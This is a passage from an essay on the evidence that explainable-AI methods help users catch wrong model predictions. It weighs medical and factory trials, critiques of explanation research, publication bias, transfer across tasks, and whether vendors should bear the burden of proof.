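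| Supported | A study whose interval excludes zero and whose estimate is large enough to be useful | Heat maps for factory workers inspecting circuit boards |

A method with only proxy evidence is still untested with users. It has a separate verdict because the proxy gives researchers some reason to think a trial would be worthwhile. They may be wrong. For example, a heat map can pass a deletion test and still leave users no better at judging the prediction.

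A statistically significant benefit can still count as a failure. If an interval ran from 1 to 4 points and the smallest useful benefit were 10, the explanation would have a real effect that was too small to matter. To count as "supported", a method needs an interval that excludes zero, but the interval can extend below the smallest useful benefit. This standard is deliberately low, because almost no method would qualify if the whole interval had to be above that level. The factory result meets the standard, but it depends on five wrong predictions and should be the first to be repeated.

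Some methods fail by causing harm. *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 257 medical students made 3,855 diagnostic decisions. The AI was right in 73% of cases, and explanations raised the students' accuracy on those by 6.3 points. When the AI was wrong, explanations made their decisions worse. The explanations were therefore tested as a way to help medical students catch wrong diagnoses, and they failed. They may still have raised accuracy overall, because the gain on correct predictions was worth about 4.6 points across all cases, and the loss on wrong ones would have to exceed 17 points to outweigh it. Even then, a hospital might decide against using explanations if the mistakes they add are more dangerous than the ones they prevent.

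### Checking claims that explanations fail

Critics of explanation methods often blame their advocates for claiming too much on too little evidence. The critics' own claims deserve the same check.

The best-known critique is *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021), an opinion piece in *The Lancet Digital Health*. It argues that current methods are unlikely to build clinicians' trust, make decisions transparent or reduce bias when doctors use AI for individual patients. It supports this with an overview of the methods and examples of how they can go wrong. The examples show that an explanation can mislead a doctor, but not how often this happens or whether the doctor would have decided better without the explanation.

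The 2021 article by Ghassemi and colleagues made a prediction based on argument, so it is not proof that explanations fail in medicine. "Unlikely" is a reasonable word for that prediction, which they limited to existing methods and individual patients. The *JAMA* trial two years later was broadly consistent with it, as heat maps recovered only about a fifth of the accuracy that clinicians lost to a biased model. That trial is the evidence to cite against heat maps as protection from a biased model.

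*Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025), also a commentary, responds to criticisms of this kind and defends a place for explanations in medicine. The exchange helps clarify what doctors might want from an explanation, but argument alone cannot establish how they will behave when they get one.

In *Explainable AI does not provide the explanations end-users are asking for*, Rozario and Čevora (2023), who write from a consultancy, claim that trust is "conclusively better served through robust validation", meaning thorough testing of the model itself. They cite research in which explanation methods disagreed and data scientists chose between them by arbitrary rules, such as using their favourite. They also report that some clients in their own projects preferred the simple explanation to the more accurate model it described, or took a feature's score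 as proof that the feature caused the outcome.

These observations are believable and match mistakes that other researchers have seen in experiments. But to justify "conclusively", Rozario and Čevora would need a comparison, for example between loan officers who get a validation report and officers who get explanations, and they describe none. Validation can also show only that the model is right on, say, 80% of applications, not whether the application on the officer's desk is one of the other 20%.

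They draw a good analogy with medicine, where patients trust drugs whose mechanism nobody understands, because the drugs have passed randomised trials. By the same reasoning, a bank should ask for a trial of an explanation method before trusting or dismissing it, however sensible or flawed its mechanism sounds.

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest claim, that explaining predictions after the fact is a flawed way to build user trust and that the field needs a new direction. Nearly 50 researchers signed this position paper, including Ghassemi, so it is not a fully independent second opinion. It offers empirical evidence for four "symptoms", and some of that evidence is sound. For instance, it cites experiments in which explanations from language models made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers.

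The paper uses the *JAMA* trial misleadingly. It reports that biased AI with explanations lowered the accuracy of 457 clinicians by 9.1 points, and presents this as a danger of explanations. It leaves out that the same AI without explanations lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. The 9.1 points measure the harm done by the biased model. If explanations had any effect in that comparison, the estimate suggests they helped slightly.

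Other evidence in the paper doesn't directly address whether explainable-AI methods support user trust in predictions. Afroogh and colleagues cite research showing that attribution methods give weight to suppressor variables, and say that this undermines the role of explanations in building trust. That research examines the mathematics of the methods, so it is only indirect evidence about users. They also cite a study in which people disliked a chatbot's explanation for its sexist behaviour because it sounded like an excuse, but that kind of apology is very different from a list of the factors behind a credit score.

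The paper also acknowledges that when an explanation lowers trust by revealing a system's limits, this can be a failure or a success, depending on the aim. That is correct, so a drop in trust can't count as a symptom of failure unless someone checks whether it was warranted. Afroogh and colleagues would prefer that expert communities verify and certify AI systems. This may well be better, but it would need the same kind of test with users before anyone could say so.

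### How unpublished results distort both sides

Publication bias arises when a study's result affects whether it is published. Suppose an explanation raises the share of users who spot an error from 55% to 60%, and many teams test it with 50 users per group. Only about 7% of the teams will find a significant benefit. With so few users, a gain must exceed 19 percentage points to be significant, so every team that finds a significant benefit will report one at least 3.8 times the true one.

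If journals accept only successes, readers will overestimate how well the method works. But a surprising failure can also be publishable, particularly in a field where many people expect explanations to help. A journal that preferred such papers could fill an issue with null results from studies of a method with the same 5-point benefit, and its readers would conclude that the method is useless. The direction of the bias in research on explanations isn't obvious, because a method's inventor has reason to leave out a disappointing user study and a critic has reason to leave out an encouraging one.

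Unreported trials make it harder to tell untested methods from failed ones. Some methods that appear untested may have had a small trial that the inventors left out of the paper, and nobody can tell from the published record how many. Pre-registration, in which researchers deposit their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data, makes such omissions easier to detect, at least for registered studies.

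### From one task to another

Cohen and colleagues ran a third experiment with reasoning questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. It again had 20 students per condition and ten questions, of which the AI got six right. This time students did best with explanations written by a language model. When the AI was wrong, students who saw these explanations answered correctly 47.5% of the time, more often than students who saw explanations by human experts or the model's probabilities.

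The LSAT result shows that a language model's explanations can help people recover from its errors, even though they didn't in the puzzle experiment. A likely reason for the difference is that readers can easily check a written argument against a written passage, but have to translate a description of shapes back into a picture. The probabilities were also less informative on the LSAT, because the model was often highly confident in its wrong answers. But the two experiments differed in several ways, and Cohen and colleagues say they can't isolate the cause. The participants were students with backgrounds in science and engineering, so we can't infer much about lawyers from either result.

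How widely a failure applies depends on its cause. The proof that SHAP scores can fit opposite behaviours of a model holds for any task that meets its assumptions. If an explanation method fails because users have nothing to check the explanation against, it should fail wherever that is true, including in much of lending. If the failure comes from one language model's written explanations, later models may not share it. The explanations in the smaller puzzle experiment came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025 that solved only 10 of 16 puzzles and sometimes needed the researchers to count the shapes for it. Current models would make fewer such errors, but their explanations might make the remaining errors more convincing, so the old result is a poor guide to whether new models would do better or worse.

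A successful result may also apply only under the conditions tested. The heat maps' success in the factory experiment quite plausibly depended on workers having a picture of a faultless board next to the one they were inspecting, so a vendor who cites that experiment to sell heat maps to a hospital may be relying on a result that does not apply there.

### Who has to provide the evidence

Moshkovitz and colleagues propose a checklist for papers on explainability. It covers whether an experiment could refute the paper's claims and whether the researchers tested the method with users in its intended setting. They cite "helps trust" as an example of a bad claim because it is too vague to test. A testable claim would be that loan officers who see a method's explanations override a share of the model's wrong predictions at least 10 percentage points higher than officers who see its confidence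 score do, and accept at least as large a share of its correct ones.

Whoever claims that an explanation method builds trust should provide the evidence. A vendor who sells a method this way knows what the product is for, chooses the claim and profits if buyers believe it. A buyer can turn the method down without proving that it fails. It is reason enough that nobody has tested the method on people like the buyer's staff, and this is more accurate than saying that explanations don't work.

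The strongest argument against putting the burden on vendors is that it would delay useful tools. Trials with professionals are slow, and most software reaches offices without one. Moshkovitz and colleagues consider a similar objection to their own proposals, that trying new methods quickly may help practitioners sooner than careful groundwork. They reply that neglecting the groundwork can be shortsighted, because sound principles may bring larger and more lasting advances. Others object that the groundwork could emerge from trying out methods, as it did in deep learning. Moshkovitz and colleagues answer that deep learning's accuracy visibly improved, whereas explainability has no comparable signal of progress. Without such a signal, a bank could use an explanation method for years without finding out whether it helps.

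The amount of evidence a method needs should also depend on how it is used. An engineer who looks at SHAP scores for ideas about what is wrong with a model can test each idea directly, and loses an afternoon if a score is misleading. A loan officer who accepts a prediction because the explanation looked sensible may never learn that it was wrong. In several experiments, explanations also led people to accept more wrong predictions, so a bank can't assume that an untested explanation is harmless.

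Critics who say that a method fails, rather than that it is unproven, need a study that could have detected a useful benefit and didn't find one. They should also name the users and the task. Otherwise, a bank might abandon a method that works for its staff because it didn't help students solve puzzles.
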